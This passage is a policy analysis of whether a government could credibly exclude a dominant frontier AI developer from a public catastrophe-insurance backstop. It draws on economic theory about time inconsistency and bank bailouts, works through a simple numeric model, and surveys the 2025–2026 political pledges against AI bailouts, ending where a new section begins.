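# Could a state credibly exclude a dominant frontier AI developer from a public backstop?

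## What a public backstop for AI losses is, and what exclusion from it would mean

A public backstop for AI losses is a state's promise to pay for damage from AI that exceeds what developers and private insurers can cover. The idea comes from nuclear power and terrorism insurance, where governments already back private insurers. No country appears to have such a scheme for AI in force as of December 2026, so any assessment of how one would work has to rely on proposals and analogies with other industries.

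The proposals mostly concern frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some proposals would attach safety requirements to the state's cover for catastrophic losses. A developer that broke the requirements would face exclusion, which here means the withdrawal of its backstop cover. Insurers also use the word for a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy.

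Exclusion is hardest to make credible for a dominant developer, meaning a frontier company whose failure would seriously harm the economy or national security. A government might threaten to exclude such a company, then find reasons not to do so when the company is close to collapse.

### How the layers work

Most designs arrange several payers in layers, and each pays only after the loss has used up the layer below. The developer pays first, from its own funds, up to an amount called its retention, which works like the deductible on a car policy. Private insurers pay next, up to a fixed limit. They charge a premium and review how the developer works.

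The next layer above the insurers is an industry pool, which covers a developer whose losses exceed its insurance. All the frontier developers pay into it, either in advance or through charges after an accident. The pool also gives competitors a reason to care about one another's safety, since each pays for the others' accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026) proposes building the pool as a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would enforce standards, review members' incidents and combine their safety research. The state pays any losses that remain after the insurers and the pool have paid.

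*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) sketched a tower of this kind for AI. The paper came from a coalition of 37 authors, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The coalition formed around the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in the market growing. Gregory Allen's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), describes the design as roughly $500 million of private retention, with an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

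These numbers are less firm than they appear. The $500 million and about $13 billion in the coalition's text are the sizes of the two private layers of the American nuclear scheme under the Price-Anderson Act. Trout and colleagues think an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions would strain private markets without exceeding their capacity, and they label the proportions of their AI tower illustrative.

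Still, the figures are good enough for an example. Suppose the pool runs out once a loss reaches $20 billion, and a widely used model fails and causes $30 billion in losses to other people. The developer and its insurers together pay the first $500 million, the pool pays the next $19.5 billion, and the state pays the last $10 billion.

Allen argues that the order in which industry and public money pay for losses matters more than the amounts. Public money should pay only after industry money runs out, so that the companies able to prevent a loss keep a stake in preventing it. This is meant to limit moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will bear part of the loss. Trout and colleagues describe the existing American backstop for terrorism losses as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

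### Why private cover stops short

In the United States, state commissioners approve much of the wording of insurance policies. By April 2026 they had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to remove AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to reporting in The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley wants to bar any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose cover merely because the plaintiff mentions AI.

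Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that two RAND researchers reviewed the filings and found that most insurers neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude AI losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such silent policies, which nobody has priced.

This mainly affects businesses that use AI. It affects developers only indirectly, and their problem is that the available coverage limits are too low. Specialist insurers that cover AI offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. According to CSIS, OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, but lawsuits run into the billions. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s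 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

Insurers hold back partly because many AI losses could occur at the same time. An insurer can promise to pay far more than it holds in reserve because its customers rarely all claim at once. But three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments of the large models that other products run on, according to Trout and colleagues, and one defect at any of them could hit thousands of policyholders together.

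Terrorism posed a similar problem, and in that case the state did step in. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers asked to exclude terrorism from their policies, and most state regulators agreed within months (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Builders and lenders faced a standstill. By the end of 2002 Congress had passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which puts federal money behind private insurers once the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack. The program has never paid out, and it expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it.

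Insurers have introduced exclusions for AI losses, but no mass AI loss has yet forced them and governments to agree on a public backstop. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares the possible structures and, for that reason, ranks a backstop modelled on those for terrorism lowest for near-term political feasibility, though highest for capacity.

Some scholars doubt that AI needs a public backstop. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that in that case a backstop would never trigger and would cost nothing. This seems to overlook that a guarantee can make a company less careful long before anyone claims on it, an effect that would not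 appear in any budget.

### Who has proposed what

The proposals differ on whether safety is a condition of access. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) links safety to access most directly. It proposes that frontier developers be required to buy private liability insurance, with an industry-run pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) behind both for extreme events. Access would depend on "adaptive eligibility criteria", which overseers could adjust over time.

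Trout and colleagues treat safety as something the state could bargain for. A government could commit to a backstop in advance and, in return, ask a developer to meet security requirements, be transparent or pay premiums. They do not say what would happen if the developer accepted these terms and later broke them.

Allen goes less far. He wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop but hold it back until a national database of AI incidents shows how large the layers should be. He separately recommends that licensed bodies verify the safety of AI systems, but he does not make passing their checks a condition of public cover. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, borrows the nuclear model mainly to make sure victims are compensated.

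Other writers propose covering AI losses with private money. Friedman (2025) would hold AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return, but investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. These bonds could add a layer of cover that pays out before the state does. However, they are expensive, and Trout and colleagues note that they supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market.

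Governments have done less than writers have proposed. In the United States, the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, observes that this sets up future fights over who pays. China has gone further towards public support. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national risk-reserve system to back specialised insurance in priority sectors, including AI, with three pilot regions. Allen, writing for CSIS, says the guidelines aim to speed up the adoption of technology, and he mentions no safety condition that a developer could break.

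### Three decisions that look like one

Suppose the developer in the $30 billion example had broken its conditions and lost its cover. People would ask whether the government was going to "bail it out", which is more than one question.

Excluding a developer from the backstop affects only who bears its liabilities. Courts and settlements determine how much the company owes, and the company remains liable for that amount without reimbursement from the state.

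Whether to rescue a developer is a separate decision from whether to exclude it from the backstop. A rescue is any public support that keeps a failing company or its services going, such as a loan, a purchase of shares or a guarantee to its creditors, whether or not the company had cover. A state could exclude a developer in March and lend it money in June. The loan would undo the exclusion if it protected shareholders from any loss, but would undo much less of it if they still lost nearly everything.

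A state can compensate the people hurt by an accident directly, then try to recover the money from the company, without giving the company anything. This would be awkward under a scheme that paid all compensation through the developer's own cover, because excluding a company that broke the rules would also hurt the victims. Much of the resistance to carrying out the threat of exclusion would come from concern for them.

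Trout and colleagues write that no government can credibly disavow in advance its implicit commitment to bail out critical sectors or give the public emergency relief. Because this claim concerns whole sectors and the public, it leaves open whether a state could refuse to reimburse one particular developer, which is all that exclusion strictly requires.

### When the threat is put to the test

How far the three decisions can be kept separate depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the excluded developer in the $30 billion accident has $131 billion on hand, the amount that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for Anthropic. The lower layers pay $20 billion as before, and the developer pays the remaining $10 billion and stays in business. The government can enforce the exclusion by doing nothing. No customer loses a service, every victim is paid, and breaking the rules has cost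 the company $10 billion. If the pool had expelled the developer too, it could have paid the whole $30 billion.

If the loss were instead $300 billion, the lower layers would still pay $20 billion, and the developer would owe $280 billion, more than twice what it holds. It would probably fail well before it had paid out all its money, because a company like this has other bills. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, found that in June Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, but had also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power.

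At that size the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the damages a court might order and so is not fully deterred by them. Its shareholders would lose their whole stake, and no more, whether the damages were $300 billion or ten times that. At least $149 billion in claims would go unpaid unless someone else paid them, and people who relied on the company's models would not know whether the models would still be running the next day.

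A company is too big to fail when its collapse would cost so much that people expect the government to prevent it. The direct damage from an accident may be the smaller part of that cost. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce American output by several trillion dollars if it set off a wider slowdown. A developer that expects help on these grounds has less reason to be careful, even if nobody has promised it anything. Economists call this effect charity hazard.

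This is a problem for the bargain that the coalition recommends. If taxpayers already carry the risk of an AI catastrophe, it makes sense for the state to say so openly and ask for safety in return. But a developer that breaks the bargain loses only the formal promise of help. It can still expect whatever help it would have expected without that promise, and the more certain that help is, the less reason the developer has to meet the conditions. A government would like to say in advance that it will refuse help, but may prefer to give it when the time comes, a problem known as time inconsistency.

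On one view, exclusion would end with the first loss the developer could not cover, because a government that depends on the company would pay to save it even after announcing that it would not, and the company knows this. On the opposing view, a state can keep the services running and pay the victims while the owners and managers lose most of what they had, and a developer that expects this has enough reason to keep to the conditions.

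## The case that the threat would not be believed

The view that a government would pay in the end rests on an argument economists have developed since the 1970s, mostly about inflation and banks. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that picks the best available policy at every moment can end up with worse results than one that sticks to a rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. It announces that it will not build dams and levees to protect any houses there. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else. But they can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer paying for levees to letting the houses flood. So people build there, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives a version in which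 the government compensates flood victims afterwards, which is closer to the AI case. Helping the victims is desirable once the flood has happened, and people know this from what earlier governments did, so they do not believe a promise of no help.

A policy affects outcomes directly when it comes into force, and also beforehand, because people act on what they expect it to be. Once they have acted, a government that chooses afresh considers only the direct effect. Kydland and Prescott show that such a choice is the best policy only if expectations do not change what people do, or if what people do does not affect how well things turn out. AI safety meets neither condition, because a developer decides how much to spend on safety before any accident, partly on the basis of who would pay for one, and its decision changes the chance that an accident happens.

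This problem can arise even when the government is competent and honest. The government in Kydland and Prescott's theory considers the whole future and still goes wrong, because nothing makes its successors consider how their choices affect people who are deciding today. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even when all households are identical and the government has no conflicting interests to balance.

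Governments do keep some promises that they later have reason to break. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy would be to let everyone copy it, yet hardly anyone proposes abolishing patents on those grounds. Kydland and Prescott wanted economic policy to follow similar rules, simple enough that any departure would be obvious and slow enough to change that officials could not abandon them on a whim. They suggested, for instance, that Congress might pass rules that take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. That exception may be harmless for monetary policy, but it would largely defeat a promise not to rescue an AI developer, because the question of a rescue would rarely arise outside an emergency.

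### Banks and the expectation of rescue

The same reasoning applies to companies that are about to fail. In Chari and Kehoe's model (*Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, 2013), the prospect of a costly bankruptcy gives managers a reason to do their jobs well, so a government that could commit to a policy in advance would leave private contracts alone. Once a bankruptcy is imminent, it can no longer change how the managers did their jobs but would still be costly, so a well-meaning government wants to step in.

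*Too Big To Fail* (Stern and Feldman, 2003) argues on practical grounds that a threat to deny large banks a bailout would not be believed. Stern was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Feldman was one of its officers. They wrote mainly about uninsured creditors, who lend to a large bank without a formal state guarantee. When these creditors expect the state to protect them anyway, they pay less attention to what the bank does with their money, and the bank takes more risk. Stern and Feldman predicted that governments would certainly breach any policy of "no bailouts ever". They did not think a legal ban would work much better, because officials would still be just as afraid that one failure would bring down other banks, and if they were afraid enough, they would find a way around the ban.

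Events seemed to prove them right within five years. The state rescued the insurer AIG, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and several major banks. Feldman later remarked in WNIN's *The Bankers Who Warned About Too Big to Fail* (2009) on how much of what they had predicted had happened.

Stern and Feldman were less pessimistic than this suggests, and argued that a government could reduce the expectation of rescue without eliminating it. When they presented their ideas at a conference in Chicago in 2000, Michael Mussa, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, told them that no government could convince a large bank's creditors that they would take losses. Others in the audience said that American laws of the early 1990s had already solved the problem. Stern and Feldman disagreed with both views and pointed to inflation, where policymakers had lowered expectations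 that few people thought would shift. Their main recommendation was to make failures less damaging, so that officials would have less to fear from refusing a rescue.

Officials do sometimes refuse to rescue a company that claims to be too big to fail. In late 2001 the lawyer for MJK Clearing, a Minneapolis brokerage in severe difficulty, argued that its collapse would hurt around 200,000 customers and a string of small brokerages across the Midwest. The Federal Reserve gave no help, and the damage turned out to be much smaller than the lawyer had claimed. An AI developer asking for a rescue would have the same motive to exaggerate. But officials suspected in 2001 that the claims were inflated, and they would find it harder to judge the claims of a company whose models run inside thousands of other businesses.

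### A two-stage model

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the government and the developer each have to weigh. It starts at the end, when the government must decide whether to rescue a dominant developer that has broken the conditions of its public backstop, lost its cover and caused a disaster it cannot pay for.

Three amounts matter to the government:

- D is the damage that a refusal would do, for example to businesses and armed forces that suddenly lose the developer's models. It leaves out the harm from the accident itself, which has happened either way.
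- F is the fiscal cost of the rescue.
- R is the harm that a rescue would do to future deterrence, because other developers would see that breaking the rules is survivable.

The government refuses only if D ≤ F + R. If D is $500 billion and F is $100 billion, R must be at least $400 billion for a refusal to make sense.

Once a disaster has happened, carrying out the threat comes too late to prevent it. Doing so can only help deter later disasters, and officials can easily neglect that benefit. Stern and Feldman quote the economist Thomas Mayer, who observed in 1975 that the costs of letting a large bank fail are immediate, while the benefits are indirect and delayed. Mayer expected officials who ignored those benefits to rescue large banks first, then medium-sized and small ones, then other financial institutions and ultimately other firms. The Federal Reserve went part of the way in 2008,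 when it supported the purchase of Bear Stearns, an investment bank, and opened its emergency lending to other investment banks. In an essay for the Minneapolis Fed, Stern and Feldman described this as a wider safety net.

Suppose that a refusal would persuade other developers to follow rules they would otherwise break, and that each year of compliance by one developer costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point. The lower risk is worth $10 billion, so the net gain is $8 billion a year. For R to reach $400 billion, the refusal would have to produce fifty such years, such as five developers complying for a decade, and more if the government discounts the future. A patient government might count all of those gains, but one facing an election in eighteen months and hospitals whose software has stopped working probably would not.

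The size of D is also debatable. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for cross-border AI harms, suggests that waiting or doing nothing after an AI incident may be less catastrophic than in a pandemic or a financial crisis. If D were $200 billion, R would need to be only $100 billion. The paper's suggestion seems reasonable for most AI incidents, but it is less reassuring about a dominant developer, whose failure would by definition do serious harm.

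A developer can also make D larger. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI benefits from looking too big to fail even if no rescue ever comes, because politicians become warier of withdrawing their support and investors who worry about a bubble feel reassured. The deals that follow give more companies and foreign governments a stake in OpenAI's survival, and they may lobby to save it if it gets into trouble.

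In the model's earlier stage, the developer decides whether to follow the rules. Following them costs it $2 billion and cuts the chance of a disaster from 1 percent to zero. A disaster would cost the owners $300 billion if the government refused to help and $60 billion if it rescued the company.

Owners who are sure of a refusal will comply, because spending $2 billion saves them 1 percent of $300 billion, or $3 billion. Owners who are sure of a rescue save only $0.6 billion by complying, so they break the rules. For owners who are unsure, let q be the chance of a rescue as they see it. Their expected loss in a disaster, in billions of dollars, is 300 − 240q. They comply as long as 1 percent of this is at least 2:

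0.01 × (300 − 240q) ≥ 2

The condition fails when q is above about 42 percent. The table shows what compliance saves the owners at different values of q, and what it would save them if a rescue cost them as much as a refusal.

| Chance of a rescue, as the owners see it | Expected saving if a rescue costs them $60 billion | Expected saving if a rescue costs them $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
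| 25% | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 42% | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 75% | $1.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 100% | $0.6 billion | $3.0 billion |

The threat can therefore fail even if the owners think a refusal is more likely than a rescue. In this example, the government needs to persuade them that the chance of a refusal is at least about 58 percent, but it does not need to make a refusal certain.

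If the developer knew D, F and R exactly, it could predict what the government would do. With the figures above and an R below $400 billion, it would be certain of a rescue and would break the rules. In practice it has to guess, and the hardest part is guessing how much a future government will care about deterring other developers.

The example understates the threat's force in one respect. It assumes that compliance removes all the risk, so a developer that complies never needs its cover, and the cover has no value to it. If compliance instead cut the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, and the cover limited the owners' loss to $60 billion, as a rescue would, the owners would comply until they put the chance of a rescue above about 71 percent, because guaranteed cover is worth more to them than an uncertain rescue. If they were certain of a rescue, they would still break the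 rules.

The owners' belief about a rescue matters only because a rescue would save them $240 billion. If it instead cost them the full $300 billion, as in a punitive rescue where the state keeps the services running but the owners lose their shares, compliance would save them $3 billion whether or not they expected a rescue. The government could then admit in advance that it would step in. Even a loss of $200 billion would be enough, because 1 percent of that covers the cost of complying. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) calls for a takeover of this general kind, though for companies that fail in the financial markets rather than because of an accident.

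Wiping out shareholders in a rescue is only a partial solution, because creditors, the group Stern and Feldman worried about, can also discipline a company. Such a rescue may still repay lenders and suppliers in full. If the companies that lend to an AI developer or sell it computing power expect to be repaid, they have little reason to ask about safety before they extend credit.

### When several developers fail together

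The discussion so far has been about a developer that fails alone. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, looked at what happens when many companies might fail at once. The banks in their model choose how much to rely on short-term debt, which lets them grow but leaves them exposed if credit becomes scarce. The central bank can help by lowering interest rates, but this affects the whole economy, and much of the harm is the same however many banks need help. Lowering rates is therefore not worthwhile for a few banks, but the central bank has little choice but to do it if nearly all of them are in trouble.

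A cautious bank in this position gives up profits and gains little in return. Farhi and Tirole write that "it is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". They also found that banks free to choose their risks would choose the same ones as their competitors, so that if they failed, they would do so when a rescue is most likely. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, because investments that hold up when the rest of the market does badly are especially valuable.

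AI developers could face a similar choice about an expensive safeguard. In the earlier example, where compliance costs $2 billion, a developer might put the chance of a rescue at 20 percent if it fails alone and 70 percent if its rivals fail at the same time. Compliance would save it about $2.5 billion in the first case but only about $1.3 billion in the second, so it will comply only if it expects its rivals to. An industry could settle into general compliance or general violation under the same law and government.

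In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer find that when only a few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, but when many fail, the regulator finds it best to bail out some or all of them. This encourages banks, especially small ones, to take similar risks. By analogy, a government could most believably refuse to rescue an AI developer when a healthy competitor was able to take over its customers. A flaw common to all the leading models would leave no such competitor. A later paper by the same economists, summarised by Farhi and Tirole, found that subsidising healthy banks to take over failed ones has similar effects to a bailout once banks have failed, but is better beforehand because it encourages banks to take different risks.

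Farhi and Tirole also describe a reason to refuse, which gives R a more exact meaning. Suppose banks do not know whether the central bank is tough or soft. A rescue shows them that it is soft, so they borrow more and hold less in reserve, and the next rescue has to be larger. Even a soft central bank will therefore hesitate. It would follow that a government already known to be soft has less reputation to protect, so each rescue makes the next refusal harder.

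These models fit a dominant AI developer only in part. In Farhi and Tirole's basic model, the central bank has no incentive to save a bank that fails alone, and breaking up large banks achieves nothing. *Too Correlated to Fail*, a policy paper published by the Minneapolis Fed, likewise argues that limits on size cannot solve the problem. But a government could be forced to rescue a single company on which its armed forces depend, even if no other company was failing. Farhi and Tirole acknowledge that size would matter in their model if a large bank's failure did disproportionate damage, or drew so much press coverage that it created pressure for a bailout. *Does Size Matter?* (Dávila and Walther, 2017) goes further and finds that size is a key influence on how much banks borrow when the government provides system-wide bailouts. A government trying to exclude a dominant AI developer might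 have to deal with both size and correlated failure, if the developer was too important to lose and its rivals had the same flaw.

### Charity hazard at AI companies

Most of this theory is about banks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Cristian Trout, 2025) considers whether charity hazard could affect frontier AI, and recommends a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which did not fund the article but could benefit from such a law.

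Trout thinks charity hazard would require at least two conditions. An AI disaster would have to be large enough to trigger an emergency government response. The government would also have to see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that it was willing, or felt forced, to prop the industry up. He considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes experts warn of, such as criminals using AI to build weapons of mass destruction or AI agents causing critical infrastructure to fail. He is more tentative about the second, but thinks it is becoming more likely to hold because administrations of both American parties increasingly treat AI as critical. He supports this with only a commentary on Vice President Vance's AI agenda and a podcast interview.

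Like the coalition's claim about critical sectors, both conditions concern the whole industry and don't determine what would happen to any one company. The government would find it easiest to refuse a developer with close competitors and hardest to refuse one it could not quickly replace.

A government can also help a developer in ways that few people would call a bailout. Trout mentions emergency services that contain the accident at public expense, relief for victims, and favourable loans or contracts meant to help the industry recover. Relief for victims does little for the owners of a bankrupt company, but loans and contracts can reduce their losses. In the two-stage example, the owners stop complying once they expect to lose less than $200 billion in a disaster. A government could therefore refuse to bail out the developer and still remove the owners' incentive to comply, if contracts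 awarded afterwards saved them more than $100 billion. A law against rescues would have trouble preventing this, because the government regularly buys from AI companies.

Trout also offers a counterexample. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, government charity towards the companies responsible appears to have been "quite limited". They relied on public emergency services and funds, but the government seems to have got its money back. Trout describes his look at the case as cursory and asks for more research on how often governments give such help when it is clear who caused a disaster. The spill is probably a better guide to accidents that a developer can afford than to those it cannot. BP, the main company involved, could pay, so the government never had to choose between rescuing it and letting it fail.

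Governments sometimes try to reduce charity hazard by charging for help that they would probably give anyway, but Trout finds that they struggle to set the right price. The American terrorism and nuclear schemes charge essentially flat rates, so a careless company pays about as much as a careful one. Safety conditions let a government treat the two differently without pricing the risk. But they work only if the government enforces them, and companies may doubt that it would refuse help to one that broke them.

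A serious accident might also turn the government against the industry. Trout considers an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He reasons that anyone who expects a regulatory backlash after such an accident should think a bailout less likely, because the two are to some extent mutually exclusive. Time inconsistency can work against companies. Kydland and Prescott suspected that investors in the 1970s were reluctant to invest in new sources of oil because they expected the government to impose price controls later.

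In the two-stage model, public anger would give the government a political reason against a rescue, so deterrence would no longer have to supply the whole $400 billion. But that anger might not be enough to stop the rescue. American banks received public money in 2008 and faced stricter rules afterwards. A government could likewise punish the AI industry with new regulation while paying to keep one developer's models running in its hospitals and armed forces.

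## The case that the threat could be believed

In November 2025 the US government declined to hint that it would rescue a leading AI developer. At a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a "backstop" would help AI companies pay for chips and data centres. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal one, she answered "Exactly", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. That night she withdrew the word and said OpenAI was not seeking a government guarantee for its infrastructure.

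David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout the next day. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place, as Albergotti (2025) reports in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*. Unnamed officials then said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

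Friar was talking about financing. Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest and lend more. A public backstop for AI losses would instead pay for harm to other people, which Friar had not proposed and Sacks had not rejected. The episode is still relevant to exclusion, because a developer that had lost its liability cover and could not pay its damages would also need public money to survive.

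Sacks's reply contains the best argument for believing a refusal. He accepts that AI matters to the country and denies only that any single company does. According to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, he wrote a few weeks later that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. The two statements are consistent, but they suggest the government would let one developer fail and might not let the whole industry fail.

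### Why a bailout would be hard to sell

Leicht, writing a few weeks after Friar's remarks, gives three reasons to doubt that a bailout was ever likely. He argues that governments rescue companies because their jobs or strategic value make them politically relevant, not because of their stock market value. The American carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, which matters much less in national elections.

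Strategic value is a better argument for rescuing OpenAI. The US government bailed out the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 because it was critical to military production. But Leicht thinks a financial crash would weaken this argument, since people would ask why a technology important enough to rescue had missed its revenue targets.

His second reason is that other companies could take over much of what an AI developer leaves behind. Much of the planned spending is on data centres not yet built and chips not yet shipped. Existing data centres can run other companies' software, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert to other uses. Investors would lose a lot of money, but the country would still have the machines and the skilled workers.

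Leicht's third reason is that AI is unpopular, and a bailout would be too. He names Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis as Republicans who were already positioning themselves against AI, and expects that no shrewd politician will want to be on record as keeping alive an industry that could not survive on the market alone.

These arguments concern a financial crash, and some apply less well to an accident. A developer facing $300 billion in damages might have had plenty of paying customers the day before, so nobody could cite weak revenue as proof that its models were unimportant. That would make the strategic argument for a rescue stronger than Leicht allows. His other two reasons apply better. Chips and data centres would still exist after a court judgment, and a company that had just caused a disaster would probably be even less popular than one that had lost its investors' money.

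Leicht himself raises a problem for Sacks's position. He finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive if OpenAI failed, because OpenAI has made so many deals and is so closely identified with AI. A government that cared only about AI in general might then have to save OpenAI anyway.

How far this applies to an excluded developer depends on why it failed. If investors had lost faith in AI, other developers would be in trouble too. But if it failed because it ignored safety rules that other developers followed, its customers could probably switch to a competitor.

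Albergotti is less worried about such failures. He describes tech companies as groups of talented people and says it is useful when a failure scatters them. When OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, almost all its employees said they would leave for Microsoft. This is good evidence that the skills would survive, but a hospital that lost its software would need a replacement before the engineers had found new jobs.

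Albergotti also quotes a dissent from the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argues that if winning an AI race against China really is existential, public money is the natural endpoint. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, responds to this kind of argument by saying that promoting national monopolies has not necessarily made countries more competitive. That is a reason not to favour one company for many years, but it would be less persuasive in the week that a military supplier ran out of money.

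### The pledges of 2026

Several groups and politicians have tried to rule out a bailout before anyone asks for one. The most detailed case is Matthew Scherer's Open Markets Institute report. He finds that supporters of past bailouts usually argued both that the company was too important to lose and that it deserved help, because its finances were basically sound or because it was the innocent victim of an outside shock.

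Scherer's weakest claim is that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and it has become harder to defend as the models have improved. He argues more convincingly that a tech company's collapse would spread less through the financial system than a bank's. His category of deserving companies also helps the case for exclusion, because a developer that had lost its backstop cover for breaking safety rules would struggle to present itself as an innocent victim.

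The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the executive branch, asks Democrats in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) to reject public funds for the industry in advance and under any circumstance. Two of its staff, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that the Obama administration was hobbled because people saw it as having rescued the bankers and left everyone else to fend for themselves. They think Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to rescue AI companies. If they are right, a pledge to refuse a bailout becomes easier to believe, because the Democrats who made it would gain by keeping it.

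AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* recommends that Congress state that policy clearly. But the institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists help the industry already gets: direct federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, faster government adoption of AI and a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centres. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that a bailout was "arguably already underway". A developer could reasonably conclude that help would continue, even if it wasn't called a bailout.

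On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution with eleven other House Democrats opposing emergency lending, debt guarantees and capital injections for insolvent AI companies. The resolution says that such companies should wind down or reorganise through ordinary bankruptcy (Casar, 2026). The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) lists among the supporters the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for its work on the dangers of advanced AI.

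The resolution's preamble is entirely about a financial bubble. However, one clause opposes "any measure to rescue insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms" and is not limited to any cause of insolvency. Read literally, it would apply to a developer bankrupted by an accident.

Senator Adam Schiff took the same position in November in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, "No AI Company Is Too Big to Fail". In his own summary, Schiff (2026) warns of a systemic risk to the economy and says Congress must make clear that taxpayers will not fund a bailout. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reports that he planned to introduce a Senate resolution against AI bailouts, which would make him the first senator to do so.

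The people who pledge to refuse a bailout also say that a crash would be terrible, and the worse the crash, the stronger the temptation to prevent it. ScheerPost's *Ocasio-Cortez Says We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout of AI Industry* (2025) reports that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned of "2008-style threats to economic stability" while opposing a bailout. Scherer calculates that American stock markets are worth more than 210 percent of GDP, compared with 150 percent at the peak of the dot-com bubble, and that about 60 percent of Americans own stock.

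Casar and Waters want to help people directly, through unemployment insurance, housing assistance and other spending that would start automatically in a downturn. Scherer likewise argues that other policies would deal better with the effects of a crash. Such spending would make a refusal less damaging and so easier to carry out, which may make the pledge more credible than its wording does. It would help less after the sudden loss of a widely used model, because unemployment payments would not restore the software a hospital relies on.

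None of these pledges is binding. Manríquez (2026) explains in *‘Let Them Fail’* that the House resolution would change no law even if it passed, and that its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have introduced a bill to turn the pledge into law. But Manríquez thinks the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections has made binding limits on the government's emergency powers a live question for the first time.

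### Refusing one developer to deter the others

A government that deals with several developers over many years has another reason to refuse a backstop, because how it treats the first developer affects what the others expect.

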